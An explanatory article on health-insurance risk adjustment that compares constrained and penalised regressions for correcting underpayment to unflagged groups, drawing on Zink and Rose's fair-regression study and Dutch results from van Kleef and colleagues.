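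The 2015 working paper by van Kleef and colleagues proposes another approach for groups such as home-care users, whose flag the regulator could include but does not want to reward in full. An insurer profits from providing unnecessary care only if the flag pays more than that care costs. The regulator could therefore set the flag's weight low enough to prevent that profit and use the constraint to cover the rest of the shortfall. The researchers did not test this idea. In the example, fixing the flag at $1,000 instead of its full $3,000 leaves a gap of $1,600 for the constraint to close. The formula then pays $10,800 for people with the condition and $300 for people without it, plus $1,000 for each group member. The squared error across the four cells is less than half of what the constraint alone produces.

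### Why total payments need a condition of their own

OLS with an intercept makes total payments equal total spending automatically, so it is easy to assume that a constrained regression does so too. It does not. With one constraint, on the group's average payment, the equation for each adjuster changes from the OLS version to

Σₖ Xₖⱼ(Yₖ − Ŷₖ) = μmⱼ

where Ŷₖ is now the constrained prediction and μ is a number that depends on how far the constraint moves the formula. The residuals no longer sum to zero for people with a flagged condition. Nor do they for the population as a whole, because the intercept is also an adjuster, one that everybody has.

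In the example, a regression with only the group constraint would pay $11,500 for people with the condition and $1,750 for people without it. The group's average payment is $7,600, as required, and the added squared error is 2.88 billion, half as much as before. The added error is smaller because the regression spends more money, paying a total of $3.7 million for people who cost $2.5 million. In general, the average payment per person in the population rises by e/(1 + D²), so the increase is largest for groups that the adjusters identify poorly. For a group with average characteristics, the regression pays an extra e for everybody.

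Most governments could not afford this, and it would not remove the selection incentive. Insurers would break even on the group but earn an average of $1,333 per person outside it. They would still have a reason to prefer people outside the group, though the difference in average profit would be half the $2,667 under OLS.

Correcting the total afterwards undoes much of the constraint's benefit to the group. If the government cut every payment by $1,200 to bring the total back to $2.5 million, it would pay $10,300 and $550, the same amounts as under the formula that closes only half of the gap. If it instead scaled all payments down by the same percentage, the group would receive $5,135 on average, leaving a shortfall of $2,465, slightly more than without the constraint.

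The simplest solution is to add a second equation, as in the example, that requires the average payment in the population to equal average spending. Van Kleef and colleagues kept total payments fixed in their Dutch models, so reducing the shortfall for home-care users by any percentage reduced the surplus on everyone else by the same percentage.

Withagen-Koster and colleagues instead set targets for two groups that together make up the whole population: people who rated their health as good and people who did not. Together, the two targets determine the total, so they have to be consistent with it. Even after reweighting, predicted spending in the survey sample was €9 per person higher than actual spending. The researchers therefore scaled spending in the sample up by about 0.4% before calculating the targets.

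A third option is to constrain the difference between the group's average error and everyone else's. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* explains the principle for constraints on predictions. Squared error splits into one part that depends on the overall average and another that depends on the difference between the groups. Changing the overall average adds error without bringing the groups closer, so the best solution keeps it the same. In a spending formula with an intercept, a constraint on the difference in errors likewise preserves the total, and in the example it gives the same payments of $12,700 and −$50.

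Zink and Rose's covariance constraint is of this kind. They also tested a constraint on the group's average alone, but the problem they print for it has no condition on the total. Solving that problem exactly as printed, with an intercept, would have raised the average payment by more than $250 per person. In their results, total payments are within about $3 per person of total spending, so they presumably held the total fixed in some way. Anyone who applies the method from the printed equations should add that condition explicitly.

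## How does a penalty differ from a constraint, and which performs better?

With a constraint, the regulator decides how much undercompensation to allow and accepts whatever loss of accuracy follows. With a penalty, the regulator adds a term that grows with undercompensation to the sum of squared errors and chooses its weight, λ. For a given λ, how much undercompensation remains depends on how much accuracy would be lost by removing it. Nakamoto and colleagues describe a constraint as a maximum level of unfairness and a penalty as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and they think different applications call for different choices.

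A penalty and a constraint can produce the same payments. Suppose total payments are fixed, and let e again be the rise in the group's average payment compared with OLS. A penalty on the group's average error depends on the weights only through e. For any given e, constrained regression gives the weights that increase squared error the least, by Ne²/D². Choosing λ therefore amounts to choosing e, which the regulator could instead set with a constraint.

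*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the general condition for this equivalence. If the loss and the constraints are convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, some penalty weight gives the same solution as the constraint. Least squares with a linear constraint meets this condition. Neural networks, the paper's main focus, usually do not, and there may be no weight that works for them.

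### Squared and unsquared penalties

Calders and colleagues proposed a penalty on the square of the mean residual difference:

minimise Σₖ (Yₖ − Ŷₖ)² + λ × MRD²

Let s be the group's shortfall per member under OLS. The part of this sum that depends on e is

Ne²/D² + λ(s − e)²/(1 − p)²

and it is smallest when

e/s = λ/(λ + K), where K = N(1 − p)²/D²

This ratio is the share of the gap that the penalty closes. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the group of 100 was $2,400 short per member and D² was 1, so K is 810. A λ of 810 closes half of the gap, a λ of 8,100 leaves a shortfall of $218 per member, and a λ of 81,000 leaves $24. No finite λ removes the shortfall completely, because squaring a small gap produces almost no penalty, while each further dollar of correction reduces accuracy more than the last. Very large weights can also make the calculation numerically unstable.

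*Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (Fukasawa, 2026) explains why penalties still often come close to constraints in practice. A constraint's Lagrange multiplier measures how much slightly relaxing the constraint would improve the fit. In large samples, the multiplier shrinks towards zero if the constrained model is correct, so a modest penalty is enough. But when the constraint corrects for a missing flag, the unconstrained formula fits past spending better, so the multiplier, measured per person in the data, stays at about 2s/D² however large the sample.

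Zink and Rose proposed a penalty on the group's average shortfall without squaring it:

minimise Σₖ (Yₖ − Ŷₖ)² + λ × (average Y − average Ŷ in the group)

With total payments fixed, the part that depends on e is Ne²/D² + λ(s − e), and the solution is

e = λD²/(2N)

For a given λ, the penalty raises the group's average payment by the same amount whether the shortfall s is $2,400, $200 or zero. In the example, a λ of 2.4 million closes half the gap and 4.8 million closes all of it. At 9.6 million, the formula overpays the group by $2,400 per member, with payments of $17,500 for people with the condition and −$1,250 for people without it. This happens because the penalty term turns negative once the shortfall becomes a surplus, so overpaying the group still lowers the sum that the regression minimises.

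The difference matters when statisticians refit a formula on new data. Suppose the shortfall in the example halved to $1,200 and nothing else changed. A constraint would still bring the average error to zero, and a squared penalty would still remove the same share of the shortfall, but the unsquared penalty of 4.8 million would overcompensate the group by $1,200 per member.

A penalty on the absolute value of the shortfall would avoid both problems. This penalty is positive whether the shortfall is above or below zero, so e still rises with λ but stops when it reaches s. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* derives a similar contrast for the gaps between two groups' predictions. Limiting the average absolute gap removes small gaps and reduces larger ones by a fixed amount, while limiting the root-mean-square gap shrinks all gaps by the same proportion.

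### Five fair regressions on insurance claims

Zink and Rose compared three constraints and two penalties with OLS. They used claims from employers and private health plans in the IBM MarketScan database, which the US government had used to develop the Marketplace formula. They drew a random sample of 100,000 people aged 21 to 63 and predicted their 2016 spending from age, sex and 2015 diagnoses. They kept 62 of the 79 condition groups then in the Medicare Advantage formula, dropping those that fewer than 30 people in the sample had.

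Average spending was $6,651, but half of the sample had spending of $1,511 or less. The 13.8% with a mental health or substance use disorder averaged $11,520, compared with $5,880 for everyone else.

Two of the constraints came from van Kleef and colleagues. The average constraint closes the group's whole gap, and the weighted average constraint leaves a share α of it open. The third constraint was new and caps the covariance between group membership and the residual at a fraction m of its value under OLS. The penalties were the squared penalty on the mean residual difference and Zink and Rose's own unsquared penalty on net compensation.

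Each method was tested by five-fold cross-validation. The sample was split into five parts, and spending in each part was predicted with a formula fitted to the other four. Where a method had an adjustable setting, several values were tried and the one with the best fairness results was reported.

| Method | Setting | R-squared | Net compensation, group | Net compensation, others | Predictive ratio, group | R-squared by the quadratic rule |
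|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | none | 12.9% | −$1,872 | +$293 | 0.837 | |
| Mean residual difference penalty | λ = 30,000 | 12.8% | −$1,208 | +$188 | 0.895 | 12.8% |
| Weighted average constraint | α = 0.2 | 12.6% | −$411 | +$62 | 0.964 | 12.6% |
| Net compensation penalty | λ = 10,000 | 12.5% | −$232 | +$34 | 0.980 | 12.5% |
| Covariance constraint | every m | 12.4% | −$46 | +$4 | 0.996 | |
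| Average constraint | none | 12.4% | −$46 | +$4 | 0.996 | |

The average constraint removed 98% of the shortfall and reduced R-squared by half a percentage point, or 4% of its value. It left $46 of the shortfall because a constraint holds exactly only for the people whose data were used to fit the model, and these results are for other people. Zink and Rose suggest that policymakers might tolerate such a small loss of fit, which seems reasonable.

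The differences between methods in the table mostly reflect their settings. The last column estimates each method's loss of R-squared from the loss under the average constraint, assuming that the loss grows with the square of the gap closed. The estimates match the published figures for all three partial corrections to the first decimal place. All the methods therefore lie on one curve, as the equivalence of penalties and constraints implies, and they differ only in how far along it Zink and Rose's settings put them.

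This affects how to read some of Zink and Rose's comparisons. They report that the net compensation penalty had an 81% smaller shortfall than the mean residual difference penalty, after trying the same values of λ for both. But λ has a different meaning in each. To close as much of the gap as the net compensation penalty did at a λ of 10,000, the mean residual difference penalty would have needed a λ of nearly 400,000, and it would then have lost just as much accuracy. Zink and Rose also describe the weighted average constraint as dominated by methods that closed more of the gap, although it had a higher R-squared than those methods.

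The covariance constraint gave practically the same results for every m tested, from 0.2 to 0.8, which is odd because an m of 0.8 should leave about 80% of the gap, or $1,500 per person. The reason may be that the printed formula compares a sum over everybody in the data with m times a covariance, which is an average per person. With tens of thousands of people, this makes the cap so tight that even an m of 0.8 allows a shortfall of only about two cents. If the code follows the printed formula, the covariance constraint was in practice the same as the average constraint, so its success is not separate evidence.

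The dollar figures have two other limitations. Zink and Rose applied Medicare's condition groups to privately insured people of working age, so −$1,872 is not an estimate of the underpayment in any real market. The sample was also small for such variable spending. If individual spending has a standard deviation of roughly $25,000, as the results imply, the average for 13,800 people would vary by about $200 from one random sample to the next. The difference between −$46 and −$232 is no larger than that. A national formula fitted to millions of people would have much less of this noise.

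### Overshooting, and the scale of λ

The net compensation penalty heavily overcompensated the group when Zink and Rose raised λ to 20,000 and 30,000. A λ of 10,000 had raised the group's average payment by $1,640. Since the effect is proportional to λ, a λ of 20,000 would produce a surplus of about $1,400 per person, and 30,000 a surplus of about $3,050. R-squared fell to 9% at 30,000. For 20,000, they report an R-squared of 11.9% and call it a 12% drop, but a 12% drop from 12.9% would give 11.4%. The quadratic rule gives 11.3%, so 11.9% is probably a misprint.

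A λ of 10,000 looks far too small to have had any effect. In the simplest case, the formula has a flag for the group. Raising the payment for each of the group's n members by e dollars then adds ne² to the squared error and reduces the penalty by λe, so the total is smallest when e is λ/(2n). Four-fifths of Zink and Rose's sample contained about 11,000 members of the group, so the penalty as printed would have raised their payments by at most 45 cents, compared with the reported $1,640.

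The results make sense if Zink and Rose divided spending by its standard deviation before fitting. The best evidence for this is in their simulations, where they also wrote the net compensation penalty as a constraint that capped the average shortfall at z. With samples of 10,000, caps of 0.2 and 0.6 left shortfalls of 81 and 241 in one scenario. The rule that generated the outcomes implies a standard deviation of about 400, so the caps correspond to shortfalls of about 80 and 240. In another scenario, with a standard deviation of about 25, the same caps left shortfalls of 5 and 15.

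The insurance data support the same conclusion. The squared penalty has the same effect in any unit of money, and it closed 35% of the gap at a λ of 30,000, which implies a D² of about 1.1. Given that value, the half-point loss of R-squared under the average constraint implies that spending has a standard deviation of about $25,000. If spending were measured in standard deviations, an unsquared penalty of 10,000 would raise the group's average payment by about $1,700, close to the reported figure. Total payments also stay fixed in the results, which would happen automatically if Zink and Rose also subtracted the mean from every variable and left out the intercept.

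This explanation is an inference from the published numbers. The file fairness_functions.R in Zink and Rose's code repository contains the functions for the main analysis and should show whether the explanation is correct. Applying the printed formula to spending in dollars with a λ of 10,000 should give almost exactly the OLS fit.

Zink and Rose suggest, as a guideline, setting λ to a tenth of the sample size, N. Making λ proportional to N is sensible because N is in the denominator of e. In one simulated scenario with a λ of 5,000, the model overcompensated the group by 51 when the sample had 10,000 people and by 3,231 when it had 1,000. In the smaller sample, predicted spending was six times actual spending.

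But a fixed fraction of N does not depend on the size of the shortfall. Because the claims data are confidential, Zink and Rose also released an artificial dataset with similar properties, in which OLS underpaid for the group by $512 per person. The best λ for that dataset was 20,000, which left a surplus of $6. A λ of 10,000 would have closed only about half of the gap. An analyst can calculate the right λ by fitting OLS, measuring the shortfall and setting λ to 2Ns/D², with s in the same units as the spending data. But that analyst has already decided how much of the gap to close, and could just as well use a constraint.

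### Changes in the weights, and computing time

The average and covariance constraints gave weights that were nearly identical when rounded to the nearest dollar. The weights for mental health and substance use conditions were considerably higher than in OLS, with the largest relative increase (180%) for schizophrenia. Relative decreases in other weights were much smaller.

Everyone diagnosed with schizophrenia belongs to the group, so increasing the weight on that diagnosis raises payments only for group members. However, OLS had already matched average predicted and actual spending for people with schizophrenia, so nearly tripling the weight leads to overcompensation for them.

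Zink and Rose fitted the models with CVXR, a general-purpose optimisation package for the R programming language, which took 7 hours for 100,000 people and 3 days for a million. In the larger run, the solution did not quite meet the software's standard for an optimum, though the results were similar. They ask whether current software could handle a national population.

This need not be an obstacle for the methods in the table. The average constraint has an exact solution that requires only the sums and cross-products of the adjusters, and Dutch researchers have fitted constrained formulas to nearly 17 million people. The squared penalty is even simpler, because it is equivalent to adding one artificial person to the data and running OLS. That person's characteristics and spending are the differences between the two groups' averages, multiplied by the square root of λ. The unsquared penalty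 adds a fixed amount to each OLS weight. With 62 condition groups, age and sex, any of these calculations requires solving about 65 linear equations.

### Simulations in which the constraints did badly

Zink and Rose also tested the methods on artificial populations of 100,000 people with nine characteristics. About 6% belonged to the underpaid group. Outcomes depended on group membership and on products of characteristics, but the regressions used only weighted sums of the characteristics and, in some scenarios, omitted a few of them. Zink and Rose drew 500 samples of 1,000 people and 500 samples of 10,000 from each population. The table gives selected results for the larger samples in the first scenario.

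| Method | Net compensation, group | R-squared | R-squared by the quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | −297 | 11.3% | |
| Weighted average constraint, α = 0.8 | −238 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Net compensation penalty, λ = 1,000 | −227 | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Weighted average constraint, α = 0.6 | −179 | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Mean residual difference penalty, λ = 5,000 | −101 | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Average constraint | −1 | −8.4% | |
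| Net compensation penalty, λ = 5,000 | +51 | −15.9% | −15.9% |

A negative R-squared means that the formula predicts individual outcomes worse than a single average for everybody. The regression with the average constraint had a negative R-squared in every scenario. In the second scenario, R-squared fell from 56.6% under OLS to −31.2%, and in the third it fell from 44.1% to −638%. The covariance constraint did equally badly. Zink and Rose conclude that both constraints often perform poorly when the regression has the wrong form, and that the net compensation penalty balances fairness and fit better.

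The paper's own simulations do not support a general preference for penalties over constraints. The net compensation penalty kept most of its R-squared at a λ of 1,000 because it closed only 24% of the gap. A constraint that closed 20% did about as well, and at a λ of 5,000 the penalty did worse than the average constraint. As in the insurance data, penalties and constraints lie on the same curve relating R-squared to the share of the gap closed. Closing the whole gap lowered R-squared far more in the simulations than in the insurance data.

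The loss of R-squared depends on the size of the shortfall relative to the standard deviation of individual spending. In the insurance data, the shortfall of $1,872 was only about 0.08 standard deviations, because a few very expensive patients make individual spending vary enormously. In the first simulated scenario, it was 0.74 standard deviations. The adjusters in that scenario identified the group's members better than those in the insurance data, with a D² of about 2.8. This reduced the loss, but not enough to offset a relative shortfall more than nine times as large.

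Zink and Rose are partly right to blame the form of the regression, because leaving out a variable that helps to identify the group's members lowers D² and increases the loss of R-squared from closing the gap. The second and third scenarios used the same outcome, but closing the gap lowered R-squared by 88 percentage points in the second and 682 in the third. The printed regression for the third scenario lacks three characteristics, none of which affects membership, so D² should have stayed at about 3.5. The reported results instead imply a D² of about 0.7, the value it would have if the regression left out the characteristic most closely related to membership. Zink and Rose therefore probably ran a different regression from the one they printed.

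Results for a real payment formula are more likely to resemble those from the insurance data, since health spending is highly variable. Still, before choosing a target, a regulator should calculate how much closing a gap would lower R-squared, and not assume that the drop will be half a point.

### Choosing between a level and an exchange rate

Because the two approaches trace the same curve, the choice between them depends on which number a regulator can sensibly set. A health ministry can easily understand a constraint such as "no more than $200 per person below actual spending", but it would probably struggle to choose a penalty weight. In the worked example, the λ of 4.8 million for the unsquared penalty means that one dollar of average shortfall in the group counts as much as 4.8 million squared dollars of individual error.

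Ramirez and colleagues argue that, in machine learning generally, a penalty weight has no meaning on its own because it depends on the units of the two quantities being traded off, and a weight that works for one problem may fail on the next. In one of their experiments, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target, though they acknowledge that a finer search might have found one that did. A method that adjusted the weight during training hit the target with 15 of the 20 settings they tried. In linear regression this difficulty is minor, because one can solve for the weight λ directly.

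The accountability argument for constraints applies more strongly to public payments. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the fairness requirement but can look like routine tuning, whereas raising a constraint's permitted shortfall is a visible change that others can contest. Insurers and patient groups could check whether a formula had met a published target for net compensation, but a published penalty weight (λ) would give them no comparable target to check.

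Nakamoto and colleagues offer a way to choose λ without interpreting it. Their procedure draws many candidate values at random, fits a regression with each, and scores each regression on data not used to fit it. The score is a weighted average of unfairness and lost accuracy, both rescaled so that their units do not matter, and the user sets the weight between 0 and 1. The score counts unfairness in the group's favour as zero, so overshooting does not improve it. This safeguard is useful because their penalty for continuous outcomes is also unsquared. Their accuracy measure counts correct yes-or-no classifications, so a version for spending would need a different measure, such as R-squared.

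Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is the better choice for a preference without a clear threshold. For example, a regulator may want to reduce a group's shortfall somewhat, but only if the model loses little accuracy. A squared or absolute-value penalty would express this preference without the risk of overshooting. Penalties also help when a regulator sets many targets at once, because constraints on many groups can leave a regression with no sensible solution. Calders and colleagues suggested penalties for that reason.

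## Who loses when one group's payments are corrected?

OLS guarantees accurate average payments for flagged groups. A constraint removes that guarantee, so correcting the payment for one group creates errors for others. Van Kleef and colleagues measured these errors in data on 16.5 million people, nearly the whole Dutch population. They rebuilt the 2015 Dutch formula and constrained it for two unflagged groups, one at a time.

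One group was the home-care users already described, who made up 2.7% of the population and had a shortfall of €1,231 per person. The other was the 2.4% who had used physiotherapy in the previous year. Dutch basic insurance covered physiotherapy only for certain chronic conditions and only after 20 visits, so these people were much sicker than average. They cost €6,422 each, compared with €1,848 for the population, and the formula paid €922 too little. For each group, the researchers closed 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and all of the gap.

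### Two corrections to the Dutch formula

The table shows average payment errors before and after a full correction. For some groups, van Kleef and colleagues give exact figures only for an 80% correction, in the working-paper version. Each group's average error changes linearly as the constraint tightens, so the table extrapolates from those figures to a full correction and marks the results "about".

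| | Original formula | Home-care gap closed | Physiotherapy gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-care users | −€1,231 | €0 | about −€380 |
| Physiotherapy users | −€922 | about −€510 | €0 |
| Five largest diagnosis groups | €0 | about +€170 to +€620 | about +€300 to +€800 |
| People in no diagnosis group | €0 | −€40 | larger shortfall |
| People in bad, poor or moderate health | −€331 | −€118 | −€8 |
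| People with no chronic illness | +€116 | +€32 | +€16 |
| R-squared | 22.5% | 22.2% | 22.0% |

The 15 diagnosis groups are risk adjusters based on hospital treatment in the previous year, and 9% of the population belongs to one. The constraint increases payments for home-care users by raising the payments for these groups. But an insurer receives the higher payment for everyone with such a diagnosis, and at least 70% of those people had not used home care. The largest overpayment, €1,280 per person, is in one of the smaller groups.

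Because total payments are fixed, raising them for one group means lowering them for others. Insurers receive up to €40 less for each person in no diagnosis group. These people make up 91% of the population, so a €40 reduction for each of them comes to about €600 million a year, compared with an original shortfall of about €550 million on home-care users. Divided among the people with a diagnosis, €600 million is an average overpayment of roughly €400 each.

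Closing the gap for physiotherapy users changes other groups' payments more than closing the larger gap for home-care users, because physiotherapy users are harder to identify from the existing adjusters. The losses of R-squared imply a squared Mahalanobis distance, D², of roughly 12 for home-care users and 4 for physiotherapy users. The formula therefore has to change other people's payments more for every euro that reaches the physiotherapy group.

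A shortfall of €40 may have little effect on how insurers behave. Van Kleef and colleagues cite an argument by van Barneveld and others that selecting customers costs money and has uncertain results, so insurers are likely to ignore small predictable profits and losses. Insurers are less likely to ignore an overpayment of several hundred euros for people with a particular diagnosis.

Many people in no diagnosis group are healthy, but some have illnesses that the formula leaves out. OLS payments match the group's average spending, but they are too high for the healthy people and too low for the others. Van Kleef, van Vliet and Oskam (2023), in *Risk Adjustment in Health Insurance Markets*, found this pattern in the much more detailed Dutch formula of 2021. Payments were €167 too high for people whose general practitioner had recorded no medical condition, and €91 too high for people with no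 chronic condition on record. Across eight definitions of good health, the overpayment ranged from €38 to €167.

Part of the €40 therefore comes out of a surplus that insurers should not have been earning. Among people without a diagnosis, a lower payment corrects an overpayment for those who are healthy but worsens an underpayment for those who are ill. The latter can include members of the group that the constraint is meant to help.

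### Effects on other unflagged groups

The two constraints also helped people they did not target. Closing 80% of the physiotherapy gap reduced the shortfall for home-care users from €1,231 to €548. Closing 80% of the home-care gap reduced the shortfall for physiotherapy users from €922 to €592. Both groups contain many people with serious diagnoses, so both gain when payments for those diagnoses rise.

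To look for wider effects, van Kleef and colleagues linked the payment data to a health survey of 14,310 people. They reported on the ten survey groups for which the original formula had a statistically significant average error. Eight were in poor health or used a lot of care, such as people with impaired mobility or a recent visit to a specialist, and the formula underpaid for all eight. Either constraint brought the average error for each of these eight groups closer to zero. For the 19% of people who described their health as bad, poor or moderate, the shortfall fell from €331 to €118 under the home-care constraint and to €8 under the physiotherapy constraint. The surplus on people with no chronic illness fell from €116 to €32 and €16, respectively.

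A flag for home care would probably not have done this, because it would raise payments only for the 2.7% of people who had used home care. The constraint raises payments for almost all the illness-related adjusters, which cover more than 20% of the population. Van Kleef and colleagues ask whether a constrained formula could therefore do better than one that includes the flag, but they do not answer the question.

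The survey results are encouraging, but the €8 figure is imprecise. About 2,700 respondents rated their health as moderate or worse, and a few very expensive patients can shift the average cost of a group that size by a hundred euros or more. The €323 improvement is much more reliable because it is the difference between two payments for the same people, so their actual spending cancels out.

The choice of survey groups is a bigger limitation. Van Kleef and colleagues selected only groups with a significant error under the original formula, so the ten groups include none that it paid for correctly. Such a group has nothing to gain from a constraint and could easily lose. The results therefore show that the constraints help many groups with existing errors, but not how many new errors appear elsewhere in the survey population.

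### Why R-squared barely changes

Closing the whole home-care gap lowered R-squared by 0.3 percentage points, and closing the physiotherapy gap lowered it by 0.5. Closing 40% of either gap left R-squared unchanged to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. Judged by R-squared alone, the constraints have little effect.

These small numbers correspond to large changes in payments. Individual spending had a standard deviation of €6,597, so its variance was about 43.5 million squared euros. A fall of 0.3 percentage points in R-squared is 0.3% of that variance, or about 130,000 squared euros per person. As shown earlier, the added squared error equals the average squared change in payments, so the typical change is the square root of 130,000, or about €360, compared with average spending of €1,848 per person.

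The original problem is just as hard to see in R-squared. The average errors for home-care users and for everyone else contribute

0.027 × 1,231² + 0.973 × 34² ≈ 42,000

squared euros, where €34 is the surplus on each person who had not used home care. This is a tenth of one percent of the variance. Both the harm to home-care users and the side effects of correcting it are tiny beside the unpredictable costs that dominate R-squared.

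The Cummings prediction measure, which uses absolute rather than squared errors, is no more informative. It started at 24.8%, rose to at most 25.0% under partial corrections, and returned to 24.8% when either gap was fully closed. It can rise under a constraint because OLS does not minimise absolute errors.

A high R-squared may even be the wrong aim. A theoretical model in *Dynamic Risk Adjustment in Markets with Persistent Risk and Manipulable Signals* (Chan, 2026) implies that payments based on predictions with a high R-squared can reduce welfare.

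### Weighing one group's gain against another's loss

Since R-squared cannot settle whether a correction is worthwhile, van Kleef and colleagues proposed a summary measure that adds up the average errors of groups. With s for a group's share of the population and NC for its net compensation,

L = Σ s × |NC|ᵖ, where p is between 1 and 2

and the sum runs over groups that do not overlap. A lower L is better. The power p determines how much more a large error counts than a small one. When p is 1, the €1,231 shortfall on home-care users and the €34 surplus on everyone else contribute equally to L, because the total amounts of money are the same. When p is 2, the shortfall contributes 36 times as much. The usual argument for squaring comes from welfare economics, where the loss from a distorted price grows with the square of the distortion.

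Van Kleef and colleagues calculated L for 64 groups, formed by combining use of home care, use of physiotherapy and the 16 diagnosis categories (15 groups and "none"). With p equal to 2, L was lowest when the constraint closed 80% of the home-care gap. Over the whole range of p, the best correction was between 60% and 80%. Results for physiotherapy were similar. They conclude that a moderate constraint can be better than both OLS and a full correction.

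A simpler version of the calculation explains why the best correction is partial. Count home-care users and non-users as one pair of groups, count the diagnosis categories separately, and add the two sums. If the constraint closes a share t of the gap, then with p equal to 2

L = A(1 − t)² + Bt²

Here A is the squared error of the first pair under OLS, and B is the squared error of the diagnosis categories after a full correction. As with R-squared, the first steps of a correction cost little and the last ones cost a lot, while each step also brings a smaller gain than the one before. L is therefore lowest at

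t = A/(A + B)

which is always between zero and one. With this way of counting, some correction is bound to look better than none, whatever the data. The data determine only how much.

The answer also depends heavily on which groups the regulator counts. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, OLS payments were $2,400 too low for each of the 100 members of an unflagged group, and the formula had one adjuster, for a condition shared by 200 people. The table gives L for that example with p = 2.

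| Groups counted | L under OLS | L with the gap closed | Share of the gap to close for the lowest L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members and non-members | 640,000 | 0 | 100% |
| The same, plus people with and without the condition, counted separately | 640,000 | 5,760,000 | 10% |
| The four combinations of membership and condition | 720,000 | 6,480,000 | 0% |

The last row is the most troubling for constrained regression. The four combinations contain all the information that the formula uses, and OLS already has the smallest squared error of any formula with that information, so any constraint must increase L. The Dutch calculation did not produce this result because its 64 groups used only the diagnosis categories. The formula also had 25 adjusters for medicines and others for medical equipment and high past costs, and the constraint changed the payments for these too. Including them in the measure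 would probably lower the best correction below 80%.

A regulator need not count every possible combination of characteristics. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics produce more than a million combinations, most with too few people to estimate an average. More importantly, insurers cannot act on most of them. Van Kleef and colleagues argue that the groups should be those that insurers can attract or deter. If an insurer can deter home-care users as a whole but cannot separate those with a hospital diagnosis from those without one, the relevant error is the average for all home-care users. They present their own groups as a demonstration of the method and warn that the results could be misleading if the groups counted poorly match those that insurers really target.

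L also gives equal weight to overpayment and underpayment. Van de Ven and colleagues would give priority to preventing underpayment for people with chronic illnesses, because underpayment gives insurers a reason to lower the quality of these people's care. They contrast this with people who choose a high voluntary deductible, whose discount may be €100 a year too large because of selection. Politicians may reasonably care much less about that error. Overpayment for sick people gives insurers a reason to improve their care, so a symmetrical measure probably overstates the harm done to flagged groups.

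### Paying too much for the sick on purpose

Some economists see overpayment for flagged patients as part of the solution. The argument comes from Glazer and McGuire's *Optimal Risk Adjustment in Markets with Adverse Selection* (2017, reprinted from 2000). Regulators cannot easily check whether an insurer offers good specialist care, so they cannot reward it directly, but they can change what the insurer receives for each kind of member.

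Ellis (2007), in *Risk adjustment in health care markets*, explains the argument with a simplified market in which half of the people have diabetes, but only half of those have the diagnosis on record. A population of 400 would therefore include 200 healthy people, 100 with recorded diabetes and 100 with unrecorded diabetes. Suppose that healthy people cost $2,000 each and people with diabetes cost $8,000 each. The table compares the payments recommended under Glazer and McGuire's approach with conventional payments, which equal the average cost among people with a recorded diagnosis and the average cost among people without one.

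| | Average cost | Conventional payment | Recommended payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes on record | $8,000 | $8,000 | $14,000 |
| Diabetes not on record | $8,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Healthy | $2,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| All people with diabetes | $8,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 |

The conventional formula pays exactly the average cost of people with a recorded diabetes diagnosis and of people without one. Yet an insurer earns $2,000 on each healthy person and loses an average of $2,000 on each person with diabetes, because some cases are unrecorded. The insurer can raise its profits by making specialist care worse and general practice better, because people with diabetes use more specialist care. The recommended formula pays twice the extra cost of diabetes for each recorded case, to cover an unrecorded case that is likely to enroll with the same insurer. An insurer with a good diabetes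 clinic attracts people with recorded and unrecorded diabetes and breaks even on them together. Total payments are the same under both formulas.

The recommended payments match those from a regression that constrains net compensation to zero for all people with diabetes. Glazer and McGuire (2002) developed this idea into the service-by-service constraints mentioned earlier. *Deriving risk adjustment payment weights to maximize efficiency of health insurance markets* (Layton, McGuire and van Kleef, 2018) shows when suitable weights exist. If the formula has more adjusters than there are services whose quality insurers choose, a constrained regression can always remove the incentive to distort those services. If there are more services than adjusters, the best weights come from OLS on transformed data.

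On this view, the €1,280 overpayment in the Dutch results is not necessarily a drawback. But the argument assumes that insurers cannot offer people with recorded diabetes better care than people with unrecorded diabetes. Ellis notes that Ma made the opposite assumption and reached different conclusions about the best payments. If insurers can treat the two groups differently, they will compete for the $14,000 patients and avoid those with unrecorded diabetes, on whom they now lose $6,000 instead of $4,000.

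*Overpaying morbidity adjusters in risk equalization models* (van Kleef, van Vliet and van de Ven, 2015) gives an example in which paying extra for one group of patients could plausibly protect another group too. The Dutch formula flagged people as having Parkinson's disease only if they had received at least 181 standard daily doses of the relevant drugs in a year. The threshold stopped insurers from collecting the payment by having a few extra pills prescribed, but it left out patients who took less. People just above and just below the threshold probably want the same neurologists and clinics, so an insurer paid extra for those above it would struggle to attract them without also attracting those below.

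The assumption is weaker for broader groups. The same researchers calculated that paying about €455 extra for everyone with any illness-related flag would remove the average shortfall on people who had a flag or reported a chronic condition. However, it would increase the shortfall from €361 to €490 for those who reported a chronic condition but had no flag. These people have many different illnesses and use different services, which gives insurers more scope to avoid them.

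### Objections to deliberate overpayment

Paying more for a diagnosis increases the reward for recording it. Ellis describes how US hospitals reported more severe cases after Medicare began paying them by diagnosis. An overpayment strengthens this incentive because the insurer receives more than the patient's care costs. A constraint, unlike a flag, does not reward insurers for extra home care, but it moves part of the incentive to hospital diagnoses, for which the insurer gains up to €1,280 on top of the normal payment. Van Kleef and colleagues therefore recommend reassessing any adjuster before overpaying for it, even if the regulator has already approved it for normal use. Van de Ven and colleagues add that payments based on past diagnoses can make prevention less attractive to insurers.

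How much weight this deserves depends on the purpose of risk adjustment, which specialists disagree about. Van de Ven and colleagues asked 25 international and 50 German experts what the goal was. In each group, only about a third thought it was simply to remove predictable over- and undercompensation. The others also wanted to protect or increase efficiency. Van de Ven and colleagues reply that regulators tend to count the efficiency lost through new payments and overlook the efficiency gained when insurers stop competing for healthy customers.

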